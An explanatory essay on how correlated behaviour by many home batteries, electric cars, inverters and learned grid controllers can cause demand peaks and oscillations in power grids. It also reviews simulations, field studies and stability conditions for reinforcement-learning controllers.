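The match between controllers is important because even a weak one adds up. Suppose 100 batteries of 5 MW each spend half their time charging and half discharging, always at full power. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, their total power typically differs from zero by

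5 × √(100 + 9,900ρ) MW

This is 50 MW if they act independently, about 165 MW if ρ is 0.1, 355 MW if it is 0.5, and 500 MW if they are identical. Using different seeds would therefore help a great deal only if the resulting controllers rarely acted together. The wind farm study gives some reason for hope, because the controllers trained from its five seeds earned nearly the same profit but differed in how often they overshot. But all five responded to the same prices for the same reason, so their actions could still be highly correlated.

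In a second stage, the controllers should retrain each month on the data they created together, to see whether they settle or alternate as in the three-battery example. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (2026) offers a useful method for this. Its agents can train either as price-takers or with exact knowledge of how they affect the price, with everything else unchanged. The researchers then freeze all but one of the agents and retrain that one against the rest. If it can earn much more by changing its strategy, the group has not reached an equilibrium and is likely to change its behaviour again at the next retraining.

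Controllers from universities may behave differently from those that companies use, and companies will not want to publish theirs. A system operator could accept the companies' controllers as sealed programs that receive market data and return a power setting, then run them together without seeing how they work.

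## Home batteries and electric cars that follow the same price

Home batteries and electric cars can also follow the day-ahead price, which changes more slowly than the imbalance price. In Europe, an auction sets a wholesale price for each hour of the next day or, since late 2025, for each quarter-hour. Under real-time pricing, a household pays that price plus a fixed amount for taxes and use of the grid. The software in a home receives all of the next day's prices in advance, so it can easily find the cheapest hours, which are the same for every home on this kind of contract.

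### A new peak at night

In one example, 100 single-family homes in a German neighbourhood share a transformer, which connects their street cables to the higher-voltage grid. Their demand peaks at 169 kW on a February evening but is about 68 kW on a windy December night. Fifty of the homes have a battery that charges at 4 kW. If all fifty charge in the cheapest hour that night, they add 200 kW, and the transformer has to carry 268 kW at a time when it used to be lightly loaded. Ten cars charging at 11 kW each, instead of the batteries, would also push the load above the February peak.

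These figures come from a model neighbourhood built by Lion Hirth, an energy economist in Berlin. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) also reviews 18 earlier simulations of home batteries, nearly all of which found a rebound peak. In one of them, Riedel, Hauschke and Schmeck (2024) simulated 74 German homes, most of them with solar panels and a battery. Real-time prices raised the homes' combined peak from 105 to 263 kW. Lilienkamp and Namockel (2025) simulated 940 German households, half of them with an electric car. The transformers were never overloaded under a constant price, but they were overloaded about 4,800 times a year when prices varied during the day.

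Even simple timers can cause the problem. In a simulation of South Australia by Wu and colleagues (2025), 1,000 cars that began charging when a cheap period started, at around one in the morning, drew up to 3,688 kW together. The same cars drew at most 871 kW under a flat price, because their owners plugged them in at different times. A learned controller that knew the prices and tried to minimise a single home's bill would probably choose the same cheap hours as a timer or an optimiser.

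### Evidence from real homes

The clearest field evidence on batteries comes from Great Britain. In *The impact of residential solar and battery storage on energy demand and the grid* (2026), Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues report a randomised study of 708 installations of solar panels and batteries in low-income homes. The homes' tariff was cheapest from two to five in the morning and most expensive from four to seven in the evening. According to Hirth's summary, the average home's imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m. after installation, about 40% above its evening peak before. BusinessGreen's *'Few better uses of public money'* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same study, the equipment cut lower-income households' bills by two-thirds, so the owners have little reason to change this pattern.

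The 40% is an average over homes that all have a battery. If only three homes in a street have one, the street's peak probably stays in the evening.

For cars, Samende and colleagues (2025) recorded charging in 96 British households whose cars an aggregator managed. The cars charged together even though the cheap period, from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., was long enough to spread the charging out. When the researchers used the recorded data to simulate two local networks, a new peak formed around 1 a.m. once about 20% of homes had an electric car, and above 30% it exceeded the evening peak. The overloads occurred only in these simulations, where the new peak reached 2.4 times the evening peak in the semi-urban network and four times in the urban one.

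Bailey and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 202 car owners in Alberta. They paid some owners a small reward for charging at off-peak times, then assigned the cars to hypothetical transformers, ten to each. The reward more than doubled the number of overloads. When a central program managed the charging instead, overloads fell by half.

All three studies used tariffs with the same cheap hours every day. Evidence on prices that change daily is less alarming. Ovaere and Vergouwen (2026) followed about 42,000 Flemish households, some of which switched to real-time pricing. Switching raised a household's monthly peak by only 76 watts. Where many of the homes on a ten-home circuit had switched, the circuit's peak rose by about 1 kW, but there was no significant effect on circuits of 25 homes. However, Flemish households pay a charge based on their own highest demand, which discourages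 them from charging everything at once.

### Hirth's objection

In all 18 battery simulations, the batteries were price-takers, so their charging never changed the wholesale price. But if millions of batteries charge at three in the morning, retailers (the companies that sell electricity to households) have to buy much more power for that hour, which raises the wholesale price. It would then be cheaper for some of the batteries to charge at two or four.

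To measure this effect, Hirth treats Germany as 190,000 copies of the model neighbourhood. When half of all homes have a battery, the country has 9.5 million of them, with a combined power of 38 gigawatts (GW). The price follows

p = 0.0018 × R³ + ε

where p is in euros per MWh, R is the demand in gigawatts that remains after wind, solar power and storage, and ε is the part of the historical price that the formula doesn't explain. If ε is zero, the price is about €49 when R is 30 GW and about €77 when R is 35 GW. An extra 5 GW of charging is thus enough to make a cheap hour much less attractive.

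The table shows the results when half the homes have a battery. The import peak is the average demand on the transformer in the 1% of hours with the highest demand, compared with the same neighbourhood without batteries.

| Result over one year | Fixed prices | Prices that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the local import peak | +83% | −6% |
| Hours in which all batteries charge or discharge at full power together | 169 | 7 |
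| Average correlation between two batteries | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Share of charging that is later sold back to the grid | 44% | 20% |

In the model, a new peak appears under fixed prices once 15 to 20% of homes have a battery, as in earlier studies. With responsive prices, the peak stays below its original level no matter how many of the homes with solar panels buy a battery.

When prices respond to the fleet's demand, its charging raises the price in the cheapest hours until several hours cost the same, so the charging spreads over all of them. The fleet also narrows the gap between low and high prices, which makes it less profitable to buy power at night and resell it in the evening. More of the batteries then mainly store their own home's solar power. Because homes differ in their consumption and the direction their roofs face, their batteries act at different times.

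### Why the power of the chargers drops out

In *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (Hirth, 2026), a short calculation shows how high the night peak can become. Suppose remaining national demand falls steadily to a minimum during the night and then rises again, changing by r gigawatts per hour on each side. On a chart it has the shape of a V. The batteries charge in the lowest part of the V and fill it to a level D gigawatts above the minimum. The filled part is a triangle with height D and width 2D/r, so its area is D²/r. This area is the energy E that the fleet takes in, which gives

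D = √(rE)

On the December night, r is 3.9 GW per hour and the batteries hold 76 GWh, so D is about 17 GW. That is 91 kW for each of the 190,000 neighbourhoods, instead of the 200 kW that the chargers could draw. Adding the 68 kW of other demand gives 159 kW, below the old peak of 169 kW. The full simulation gives 163 kW for the same night.

The power of each charger does not appear in the formula. In the simulations, doubling it raised the fixed-price result from +83% to +214%, but barely changed the result with price feedback, from −6% to −5%. The exact price formula hardly matters either, because the batteries keep shifting their charging to the cheapest hour until demand is level, whether the price rises steeply or gently with demand. The earlier studies' results thus depend heavily on charger power, which may have little influence in a large market.

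When Hirth doubled both the capacity and the power of the batteries, the peak rose by 12% even with price feedback. It also rose by 23% when measured consumption from Zurich replaced the artificial consumption profiles. Whether batteries reduce the local peak therefore depends on the details of the model, but fixed prices greatly exaggerate the peak in nearly every version.

### Electric cars

*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) applies the same method to cars that charge at 11 kW and can supply power to the home or the grid. When half of the households have such a car, the import peak rises by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with responsive prices. These figures are adjusted for the 18% that the cars add to the neighbourhood's electricity use. The transformer has to carry the unadjusted peak, which rises by about a quarter even with responsive prices.

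Of the 38 simulations of car charging that Hirth reviewed, 34 kept prices fixed. The other four offer some independent support, although they are less optimistic than Hirth's own results. Lilienkamp and colleagues (2025) combined a model of the European electricity market with thousands of German local grids. Fixed prices made the national peak in car charging 75% higher than responsive prices did. Even with responsive prices, the cars added as much as 40 GW of demand in single hours, and grid operators would have to move up to 7.8 GW of charging in 2030 to protect transformers.

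Verzijlbergh and colleagues (2014) let the charging of Dutch cars raise the price and found no new peak on a local cable when the country had 2 GW of wind power. With 15 GW, the cable's peak rose by 47%, partly because the cars used more electricity. A lot of wind makes some hours very cheap, so more cars have to charge in those hours before the price evens out. Hirth's car simulations show the same tendency in a scenario for 2035, though price feedback still removes more than four-fifths of the increase found with fixed prices.

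### Can retailers foresee the response?

Hirth's model calculates all prices and charging plans for a month together, so that they are consistent with one another. In a real market, the retailer bids first, the auction then fixes the price, and the software in each home decides when to charge only after that. Prices can therefore reflect the charging only if somebody predicted it before the auction closed.

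Retailers have a good reason to predict how their customers will respond. One that buys too little power for the cheap hours has to pay the imbalance price for the rest. If retailers keep making this mistake, trading companies can profit by buying power for those hours in the day-ahead auction and selling it later, which pushes the day-ahead price up. Over time, these incentives should bring real prices closer to the model's. But Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate their customers' response. Where nobody anticipates it, the cheap hours stay cheap in the auction, and the fixed-price simulations are a better guide to the next night.

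The British and Canadian field results are compatible with Hirth's argument for a related reason. A tariff that is always cheap from two to five in the morning does not change with each night's charging. If many homes adopt it, the retailer's costs in those hours will rise, but households will pay the same price until the retailer changes the tariff. The fixed-price calculation therefore remains correct for such tariffs.

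### Flipping between two hours

Accurate prediction does not solve the problem if all the batteries are identical. Suppose one retailer serves 100,000 homes, each with a battery that needs one hour of charging at 4 kW during the night. Without the batteries, electricity would cost €40 per MWh at two o'clock and €44 at three, and every 100 MW of charging raises that hour's price by €2. If 300 MW charge at two and 100 MW at three, the price is €46 in both hours, and no household can save money by switching hours.

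The retailer works this out correctly and buys those amounts. The households then see the same price for both hours, so nothing makes the software send exactly three-quarters of the batteries to the earlier hour. Suppose the software always picks the earlier hour when prices are equal, and the retailer expects each later night to be like the one before.

| Night | Charging the retailer expects at 2 and 3 a.m. (MW) | Posted prices (€/MWh) | Actual charging at 2 and 3 a.m. (MW) |
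|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 and 100 | 46 and 46 | 400 and 0 |
| 2 | 400 and 0 | 48 and 44 | 0 and 400 |
| 3 | 0 and 400 | 40 and 52 | 400 and 0 |
| 4 | 400 and 0 | 48 and 44 | 0 and 400 |

From the second night onwards, the whole fleet alternates between the two hours, and the retailer's forecast is wrong by 400 MW in both, because each attempt to correct the last error causes the next one. The neighbourhoods get the full rebound peak every night, even though prices respond to that forecast.

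The retailer could base its forecast on the average of all earlier nights. Averaging ended the swings among the three separately trained batteries, but here it steadies only the prices, which settle close to €46. The batteries still all move to the same hour, two o'clock on about three nights out of four and three o'clock on the others, because they all respond to even a tiny price difference.

Differences between the batteries can end the flipping. Suppose homes' preferences are spread evenly, from those that would charge at three only if it were at least €16 cheaper than two o'clock to those that would choose three even if it were €16 more expensive. The charging at two o'clock then goes from 200 MW on the first night to 250, 225 and 238 MW, and settles at about 233 MW. The loop gain is 0.5, meaning that an error of 100 MW in the retailer's forecast changes the actual charging by 50 MW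 in the opposite direction. If the range of preferences were a quarter as wide, the loop gain would be 2 and the flipping would continue.

Hirth acknowledges that flipping is possible with identical batteries and tested part of the problem. When each household chose at random among its equally cheap charging plans, the average import peak fell 4% from its original level instead of 6%. This shows that lack of coordination does little harm if the choices are independent. But Hirth set the probabilities so that the expected total matched the calculated equilibrium. A hundred thousand copies of one program that all prefer the earlier hour would not follow those probabilities or choose independently.

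How often real fleets would flip is an open question. The correlation of 0.54 suggests that homes with their own solar panels differ a good deal. Batteries without solar panels, which only buy cheap power and sell it at a higher price, are much closer to the identical batteries in the example.

One solution is to update the price as devices commit to charging times. Flath and Gottwalt (2016) simulated 900 households with electric cars and local wind power. A price posted in advance made the peak about eleven times as high as under a flat tariff. When the price changed after each car chose its charging times, the peak fell well below the flat-tariff level. Another is a contract that lets the retailer control the battery directly in return for a discount or free charging. The retailer can then charge 75,000 batteries at two and 25,000 at three, as it planned, and no household has to choose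 between equal prices.

### Neighbourhoods with many batteries

Price feedback works across a whole market, while a transformer serves perhaps a hundred homes. Germany has a single wholesale price, so charging in one suburb hardly changes it. The feedback protects that suburb's transformers only if many other places have similar numbers of batteries.

Hirth tested this by reducing the number of model neighbourhoods with batteries while keeping batteries in half of the homes in each. With half as many neighbourhoods, the local import peak rose by 4% despite the price feedback, and with a quarter as many it rose by 24%. If only one neighbourhood in the country had batteries, the peak would rise by 83%, the same as with fixed prices. Cars are more sensitive to clustering. With a quarter as many neighbourhoods, they raised the import peak by about three-quarters in Hirth's simulations.

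Affluent suburbs with many detached houses are likely to have more batteries and electric cars than the average district, so some clustering is likely. Hirth accepts that such places may need special measures, such as letting the grid operator reduce charging when a transformer nears its limit. A network charge that is lower at fixed times of night could make the problem worse. It acts as a second price that does not respond to demand, and it gives all the homes another reason to choose the same hours.

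### Local overload and national balance

A local transformer can be overloaded while the national grid remains stable. A transformer can tolerate a short overload, but a long one can damage it or cut off the homes it supplies. If retailers foresaw the 2 a.m. peak, they have already bought the power for it, so the balance between national supply and demand is not at risk. The extra night-time demand that overloads one street's transformer can even help the country by using wind power that would otherwise be wasted.

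Flipping is more dangerous for the national grid because the charging happens in an hour for which nobody bought power. In the two-hour example, the country would be 400 MW short in one hour and have 400 MW too much in the other. A retailer that noticed in time could trade the difference during the night, and balancing reserve would have to cover the rest. The fleet in Hirth's model is almost a hundred times as large, at 38 GW. If a tenth of it started charging unexpectedly at the same moment, the extra demand would exceed continental Europe's first-layer reserve of 3,450 MW.

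## Inverters coupled through voltage and frequency

Batteries and cars that follow a price affect one another over minutes or hours. Inverters also affect one another physically, within a fraction of a second, because each measures a voltage and a frequency that all of them help to set. Several grids with a lot of solar power have developed rapid oscillations that engineers suspect come from this coupling between conventional inverters. Learned controllers have been studied only in simulations, where some made the grid oscillate and others steadied it.

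### Voltage swings in Australia and the Netherlands

*Mysterious voltage oscillations* (Parkinson, 2026) reported on 1 December that unexplained voltage oscillations had appeared in Australia and that rooftop or other small-scale solar was the suspected cause. The oscillations may delay plans to run the grid without synchronous generators, the rotating machines in conventional power stations that turn in step with the grid's frequency.

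Australia has had similar trouble with large solar farms. In September 2019, after weeks of voltage fluctuations, the system operator AEMO limited the output of five of them, according to pv magazine's *Australia's AEMO radically curtails output of five large solar farms* (2019). It lifted the limits in April 2020, as PV Tech's *Constraints on Australian solar farms lifted following ‘mammoth’ industry effort* (2020) reports.

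Four months later, a line disconnected in the West Murray region, which spans parts of New South Wales and Victoria, and the voltage there began to swing 15 to 20 times a second. Engineers call such oscillations sub-synchronous because they are slower than the current's 50 or 60 cycles a second. AEMO's *High level summary of WMZ subsynchronous oscillations* describes repeated episodes lasting from a few seconds to several minutes, some without any obvious disturbance. The swings are usually small, but several reached between 1 and 2.2% of the voltage. AEMO's *Sub-synchronous oscillations in the West Murray Area* (2023) reports that their onset correlates somewhat with changes in sunlight. Elsewhere in Victoria, sub-synchronous oscillations have occasionally stayed above 1% of the voltage for hours, according to *Mitigating oscillations in the Victorian transmission network* (2026).

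If small-scale solar is responsible for the latest case, it will be harder to deal with than the 2019 case, when AEMO could name five solar farms and limit each one. This is because hardly anyone records the behaviour of individual rooftop systems several times a second.

The Dutch oscillation is slower, at about 3.5 hertz, but still far faster than the minutes-long swings in activated reserve. *Investigation of Persistent Sub-synchronous Oscillations in the Netherlands* (Boricic, 2025) describes TenneT's measurements. Minor events began in spring 2023 and became much stronger and more frequent in 2024, especially on sunny weekends. In one recording, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid swung by about 2 kilovolts, while the power on nearby lines swung by about 30 MW.

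On Sunday 9 June 2024, the oscillation lasted from about 8 a.m. until 5 p.m. Inverters supplied more than 90% of Dutch generation that day. Between April and August, TenneT saw the oscillation only when that share was above roughly 70%, and never at night.

The main effect so far has been lamps flickering visibly for hours. A swing of 30 megawatts is tiny on a grid with a peak load of about 21 gigawatts, and by March 2025 it had not led to anything worse. But Boricic doesn't know how large a swing the grid can safely tolerate. In 2024, a much faster resonance of about 500 hertz on TenneT's German grid disconnected or damaged several of the direct-current links that bring offshore wind power ashore. A similar event could remove several gigawatts at once.

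### Why well-behaved inverters can oscillate together

Most inverters use a phase-locked loop to stay in step with the grid, because they have no heavy rotor to keep them there. The loop continuously estimates where the voltage wave is in its cycle so that the inverter can time its current to match. Many inverters also correct the voltage, raising or lowering it by supplying or absorbing reactive power. This power, measured in megavars, flows back and forth without delivering any energy on average.

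Near large synchronous generators, the grid is strong, meaning that an inverter's output barely changes the voltage it measures. At the end of a long line, or when few synchronous generators are running, the grid is weak and the same output changes the voltage substantially. The inverter is then tracking a voltage that depends partly on its own recent output and that of its neighbours.

Suppose five solar parks share a connection point, and each responds to a voltage error of 1% with 10 megavars. On a strong grid, where one megavar shifts the voltage by 0.01%, their combined 50 megavars shift it by 0.5%, so the loop gain, as defined in the earlier battery example, is 0.5. On a weak grid, where one megavar shifts the voltage by 0.04%, the same five parks shift it by 2%. The loop gain is then 2, and if the parks act on slightly old measurements, each correction overshoots by more than the last.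 One park alone on the weak grid would have a loop gain of 0.4 and would pass a test there.

Real inverters adjust continuously instead of in rounds, so the exact limit differs, but the example shows why instability is most likely on sunny weekends. More solar parks are responding then, and fewer synchronous generators are running to hold the voltage steady, both of which raise the loop gain.

Even a single solar park can oscillate. *Analysis of 0.1-Hz Var Oscillations in Solar Photovoltaic Power Plants* explains swings in reactive power that take about ten seconds and appear once a park exports enough power. Instructions from the park's central controller reach the inverters late. At high output, the voltage is also more sensitive to reactive power, so the late correction is too large.

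The phase-locked loop can cause trouble in a similar way if it follows the voltage too quickly, because it then also follows disturbances that the inverters have just made. In *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions*, Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) attribute oscillations on weak grids to interactions between inverter controls and the grid's electrical properties. Their examples include 3.5-hertz oscillations on Hydro One's network in Canada, the same frequency as in the Netherlands, and 4-hertz oscillations in Texas.

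### The search for the Dutch source

The Dutch swings are strongest in the north of the country and weaker in Germany, so the source is probably Dutch. The north has many large solar parks and two high-voltage direct-current links, which connect to the rest of the grid through very large converters. Early tests on one of these converters showed that it amplifies oscillations below 4 hertz when the grid is weak and the converter's voltage control is on.

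TenneT also found a solar park whose reactive power oscillated when its inverters tried to produce a higher alternating voltage than their direct-current side could support. A cap on that voltage now prevents this, but the grid has oscillated since, including in early March 2025. Boricic suspects there are more sources.

Some of the measurements are hard to reconcile. Oscillation at 3.5 hertz suggests that the fairly slow controllers that regulate voltage are involved. These controllers work through reactive power, yet ordinary power swings about three times as much. By contrast, only voltage and reactive power oscillated at the solar parks in the ten-second case. Boricic tentatively proposes that voltage control in solar parks starts the Dutch swings and that a direct-current link then amplifies them as ordinary power.

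It is also unclear why the oscillation slows from about 3.8 to 3.4 hertz as solar output and the size of the swings increase. If one faulty machine were driving the oscillation at its own frequency, that frequency should stay the same. The change is easier to explain if several controllers are interacting.

TenneT cannot easily test all the suspected sources together. Most of the solar parks connect to regional grids run by other companies, so TenneT has few measurements and models of them, and in March 2025 it had no detailed simulation of the whole area. It is installing more instruments and considering whether to keep some synchronous generators running on sunny days.

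Instruments that report too slowly can also show the wrong frequency. Dominion Energy (2021), an American utility, found an oscillation at several substations with solar plants that appeared at sunrise and disappeared at sunset. Recordings taken 960 times a second showed that its frequency was 22 hertz. Instruments that report only 30 times a second showed 8 hertz, because at that rate the two frequencies produce the same readings. An engineer relying on the slower instruments would look for the wrong kind of controller.

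Better monitoring can shorten the search for a faulty plant. Reactive Technologies' *Oscillations* (2026) reports that the British operator NESO used to need two to three months to find and disconnect one and now needs two to three hours. The company supplies the monitoring system, so it has an interest in the comparison. *Oscillations* mentions batteries with incorrect inverter settings as one cause and warns that every software update to a controller carries a risk. In Scotland, NESO keeps the grid above a minimum level of damping, at which each swing is about half the size of the one before.

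### The swing equation

Batteries in the first layer of balancing reserve usually change their power in proportion to the frequency deviation, though an inverter could follow almost any other response curve. Reinforcement learning might find one that holds the frequency closer to its target or uses less power, but many inverters with such curves would then be acting on the same frequency. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) gives a condition under which these inverters cannot destabilise a simplified grid, however many there are.

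Their starting point is the swing equation, which describes how the frequency changes at each connection point i on the grid:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i

M_i · dω_i/dt = p_i − D_i·ω_i − u_i(ω_i) − Σ_j B_ij · sin(θ_i − θ_j)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_i | How far the voltage wave at point i is ahead of a wave at exactly the target frequency |
| ω_i | The deviation from the target frequency at point i |
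| M_i | The inertia of the rotating machines there |
| p_i | Supply minus demand at point i before anything responds |
| D_i | The natural response of generators and appliances to each unit of frequency deviation |
| u_i(ω_i) | The controller's response, counted as power taken off the grid |
| B_ij | The strength of the line between points i and j |

The sum at the end is the power that flows from point i to its neighbours. The equation is a version of Newton's second law, with inertia times acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. If a power station fails, p_i becomes negative and the frequency falls. A helpful controller then adds power, which means u_i is negative.

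Cui and colleagues' condition is that the response u_i must be zero when the deviation is zero and must never decrease as the frequency rises. The usual straight line meets this condition, as does a curve that is gentle for small deviations and steep for large ones.

### Why the condition is enough

The grid behaves like a set of heavy masses (the rotating machines) joined by springs (the lines), with D_i and u_i acting as brakes. Cui and colleagues show that if every controller meets the condition, the brakes always remove energy from a swing.

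There is only one frequency deviation, ω*, at which the grid can come to rest. At that point, the total imbalance has to equal the total response:

Σ p_i = Σ u_i(ω*) + ω* · Σ D_i

The right-hand side always increases with ω*, so only one value can satisfy the equation.

Now define a quantity V that measures how far the grid is from rest:

V = ½ · Σ M_i · (ω_i − ω*)² + W

The first term is the energy of motion of the masses, and W is the energy in the stretched springs, both measured relative to the resting point. V is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, as long as the angles θ at the two ends of every line differ by less than 90 degrees. If V always falls until it reaches zero, the grid returns to rest. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function.

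To see whether V falls, take its rate of change and insert the swing equation. The spring terms cancel, because the lines pass energy from one machine to another without losing any. This leaves

dV/dt = −Σ D_i · (ω_i − ω*)² − Σ (ω_i − ω*) · [u_i(ω_i) − u_i(ω*)]

The squares in the first sum can't be negative, and neither can the products in the second. If the frequency at point i is above its resting value, the first factor is positive and the second is positive or zero, because u_i never decreases. If the frequency is below its resting value, neither factor can be positive. V therefore falls whenever any machine is off the resting frequency.

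V could still stop decreasing for an instant if every frequency was right but the angles were not. Cui and colleagues therefore add a small term to V and prove that the modified V decreases at least exponentially.

Each device contributes its own term to the second sum, and that term does not depend on any other device's rule. A manufacturer could therefore check one device's response curve without knowing anything about the others. Adding more devices that meet the condition only adds damping. The 120 batteries in the earlier loop-gain example were unstable because they responded to old figures, whereas the controllers in this proof respond to the frequency at that instant.

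Requiring zero response at zero deviation keeps devices idle when nothing is wrong. The stability argument depends only on the response never decreasing as the deviation increases.

### Learned controllers without the condition

A learned curve can easily break the condition. Suppose a battery supplies 10 MW when the frequency is 0.1 hertz too low but only 4 MW when it is 0.2 hertz too low. If the frequency falls from the first level to the second, the battery cuts its output by 6 MW when the grid needs more power, so over that range it amplifies the frequency swing.

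Cui and colleagues tested this on a standard ten-generator model of the New England grid. They trained one set of neural networks that could learn any curve, and another built from straight segments whose slopes could not be negative. They trained both sets to keep the largest frequency deviation small without using much power. Each training run started from a small random disturbance and covered two seconds of simulated time.

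Both sets of controllers appeared to learn successfully, because their training losses fell and then levelled off. But when the researchers ran the trained controllers, the unconstrained set produced very large oscillations. The constrained set returned the grid to equilibrium and performed better than the best linear response.

Cui and colleagues say the controllers failed because training can check only a finite number of disturbances. The short training runs may also have contributed. A swing that grows by 20% per second is only 44% larger after two seconds, which worsens the training score only slightly, but it is about six times as large after ten. The experiment shows that a good training score is poor evidence of stability, even for controllers that one program trained together on the same grid. It reports only one set of controllers, so it doesn't show how often unconstrained learning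 fails.

### What the proof assumes

The proof's most important omission is delay. In it, each device instantly measures the frequency at its own connection point and changes its power, but real inverters need time for both steps.

In this example, a shortage of 1,000 MW in a single area makes the frequency fall by 1 hertz per second. Each 10 MW battery supplies 50 MW per hertz of deviation, so it reaches full power at 0.2 hertz. Any number of these batteries is stable if they respond without delay. If there is a delay and no other damping, the swings die out only if the total response in MW per hertz, multiplied by the delay in seconds, is less than π/2 times the area's inertia of 1,000. The table gives the largest number of batteries that meets this limit.

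| Delay | With the original inertia | With half the inertia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 314 | 157 |
| 0.2 seconds | 157 | 78 |
| 0.5 seconds | 62 | 31 |

All these batteries follow the same straight-line response curve, which meets the condition, but with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the 158th battery makes the grid unstable. Replacing half of the rotating machines with solar panels has the same effect as doubling the delay. A rule based on response curves would therefore also need to limit the delay and the total response, and someone would have to keep track of the total.

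Cui and colleagues simulated a more realistic system than the one in their proof, with a detailed model of the generators and the phase-locked loops that inverters use to measure frequency. The constrained controllers stayed stable in these simulations, so small lags do not necessarily make them unstable.

The proof also assumes that voltage is constant everywhere and ignores reactive power. Studies of frequency often make these simplifications, but they leave out the mechanism that engineers suspect in Australia and the Netherlands. Inverters could all satisfy the condition and still make the voltage oscillate.

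Finally, the response must depend only on the present frequency. The learned battery controllers for the Belgian market also use the price, the time and the battery's charge. An empty battery stops supplying power regardless of its response curve, and a battery may switch from discharging to charging because the price has dropped, even while the frequency is falling.

### Ten agents trained together

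The condition protects a grid from separately designed controllers by limiting what each may learn. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) instead let the controllers learn more freely but train them together.

Earlier work described in the study gave good reason to try this. Neural networks learned to imitate a central controller using only local measurements, and they could match its decisions closely on recorded data. But when every generator ran its own network, the networks failed to stabilise the grid unless most of the control was left to the generators with the most inertia. A later version periodically averaged the networks into a shared one. This helped when a moderate share of the generators had a learned controller, but worked less well as the share grew.

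The likely reason is that an imitation test scores each decision separately. On a live grid, a small error changes the frequency, and every other network then responds to the changed frequency. Recorded data contain none of these responses, which is also a problem for battery controllers trained on recorded prices.

The new study uses the same New England model as Cui and colleagues. Each of the ten generators has a battery and a learned agent. The agent observes its generator's frequency and angle, its own last action, and the frequencies of the two generators with the strongest electrical connection to its generator. A short circuit hits the grid, and protective equipment clears it by disconnecting a line. The agents then have to resynchronize all the generators.

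Each agent first learns to copy a conventional local controller, because agents that start with random behaviour rarely stabilise the grid and so have little success to learn from. All ten agents then train by reinforcement learning with a shared reward, which falls when frequency or angle deviates, when the agents use a lot of battery power, or when they change that power abruptly. During training, a separate program called the critic observes all the agents and estimates how well the whole grid is doing. Training also periodically averages the agents into one network, then adapts that network separately to each generator's characteristics.

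After training, each agent acts alone, without the critic. The agents stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, which combined eight faults with three clearing times. Three of the eight faults had not occurred in training. On average, the grid settled 72.4% faster than under a conventional central controller, and the agents used between a seventh and a fourteenth as much control power.

Ten companies that each trained their own software would be doing the opposite. The method is called federated learning, which usually means that participants share network settings but keep their data to themselves, but here the critic needs every agent's measurements. The agents also share a reward, so none of them gains by making the grid less stable. The trials therefore support joint training as a remedy, but they don't show how an agent from one training run would behave beside nine from others. They also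 don't amount to a proof, since an untested fault could turn out differently.

### Learning to damp an oscillation

Learning can also help with the kind of oscillation that conventional inverters cause. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a 2009 event in southern Texas. A high-voltage line disconnected, leaving a wind farm attached to the grid through a single long line. This line contained capacitors, which let it carry more power but also gave it a natural frequency. The wind farm's controls fed energy into that resonance, causing strong oscillations.

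The simulated farm delivers about 200 MW. The researchers started the oscillation by raising the farm's control gains, the settings that determine how strongly its controls react to an error. Raising one group of gains from 2 to 4 produced unwanted currents at 12 hertz on a 60-hertz grid.

They then trained a small neural network to choose the gains. Its input was a fraction of a second of the farm's power output, and its reward was higher when the oscillation contained less energy. The oscillation began one second into the test, and the researchers switched on the learned controller at five seconds. The swings in ordinary and reactive power then became much smaller.

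Mukherjee and colleagues argue that hand-written rules are insufficient for such complex oscillations, but their test doesn't show this because they did not compare learning with a hand-written rule. A higher gain caused the problem, so a rule that lowered the gain whenever the power began to swing might have worked too. The case for learning would be stronger on a grid where the right setting changes with the weather and the generators in use.

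The test also involved only one wind farm. If several neighbouring plants each had such a learned controller, whenever one controller changed its gain, it would alter the oscillation the others were trying to damp. Two plants might then both reduce their response when only one needed to, or keep adjusting to each other. This is the same non-stationarity that affects trading agents, but it would unfold within seconds.

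Testing several plants together requires a detailed simulation of all of them. Simulating even one farm was so slow that the researchers restricted the range of gains and reused representative runs for similar settings. For the northern Netherlands, TenneT would first have to build the wide-area model that it lacked in March 2025, including the solar parks on other companies' grids.

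## Shared clocks, settings and forecasts

The swings in Dutch reserve depended on feedback, with each company responding to an imbalance that the others had just changed. Devices can also act together without feedback if they switch at the same grid frequency, start at the same time or use the same forecast.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

From 2005 and 2006, German rules required solar panels and other generators on low-voltage networks to switch off immediately if the grid frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Switching off helps lower the frequency because it reduces the surplus of power. Solar panels supplied a negligible share of electricity then, so it hardly mattered that every inverter had the same threshold. But by 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, around 70% of it on low-voltage networks, according to Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys.

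The German economics ministry (BMWi) estimates in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 GW could have shut down abruptly in unfavourable conditions. Döring puts the worst case at 14 GW. Both are several times the sudden loss of 3 GW that the European grid can absorb.

Suppose a fault leaves the grid with a surplus of 2 GW on a sunny day, and the frequency climbs to 50.2 hertz. If 9 GW of solar power then switches off, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW. Even with 3 GW of reserve at full power, the grid is 4 GW short and the frequency falls fast. It could then have reached a second shared threshold of 49.5 hertz, at which wind farms and small biomass, hydro and heat-and-power plants with a total capacity of 27 GW were set to disconnect.

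The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006. Germany had too little solar power then for the cut-off to do much damage.

Each inverter correctly followed a fixed rule to switch off at 50.2 hertz. This required no feedback between inverters, since each would have switched off at that frequency even if all the others had stayed on.

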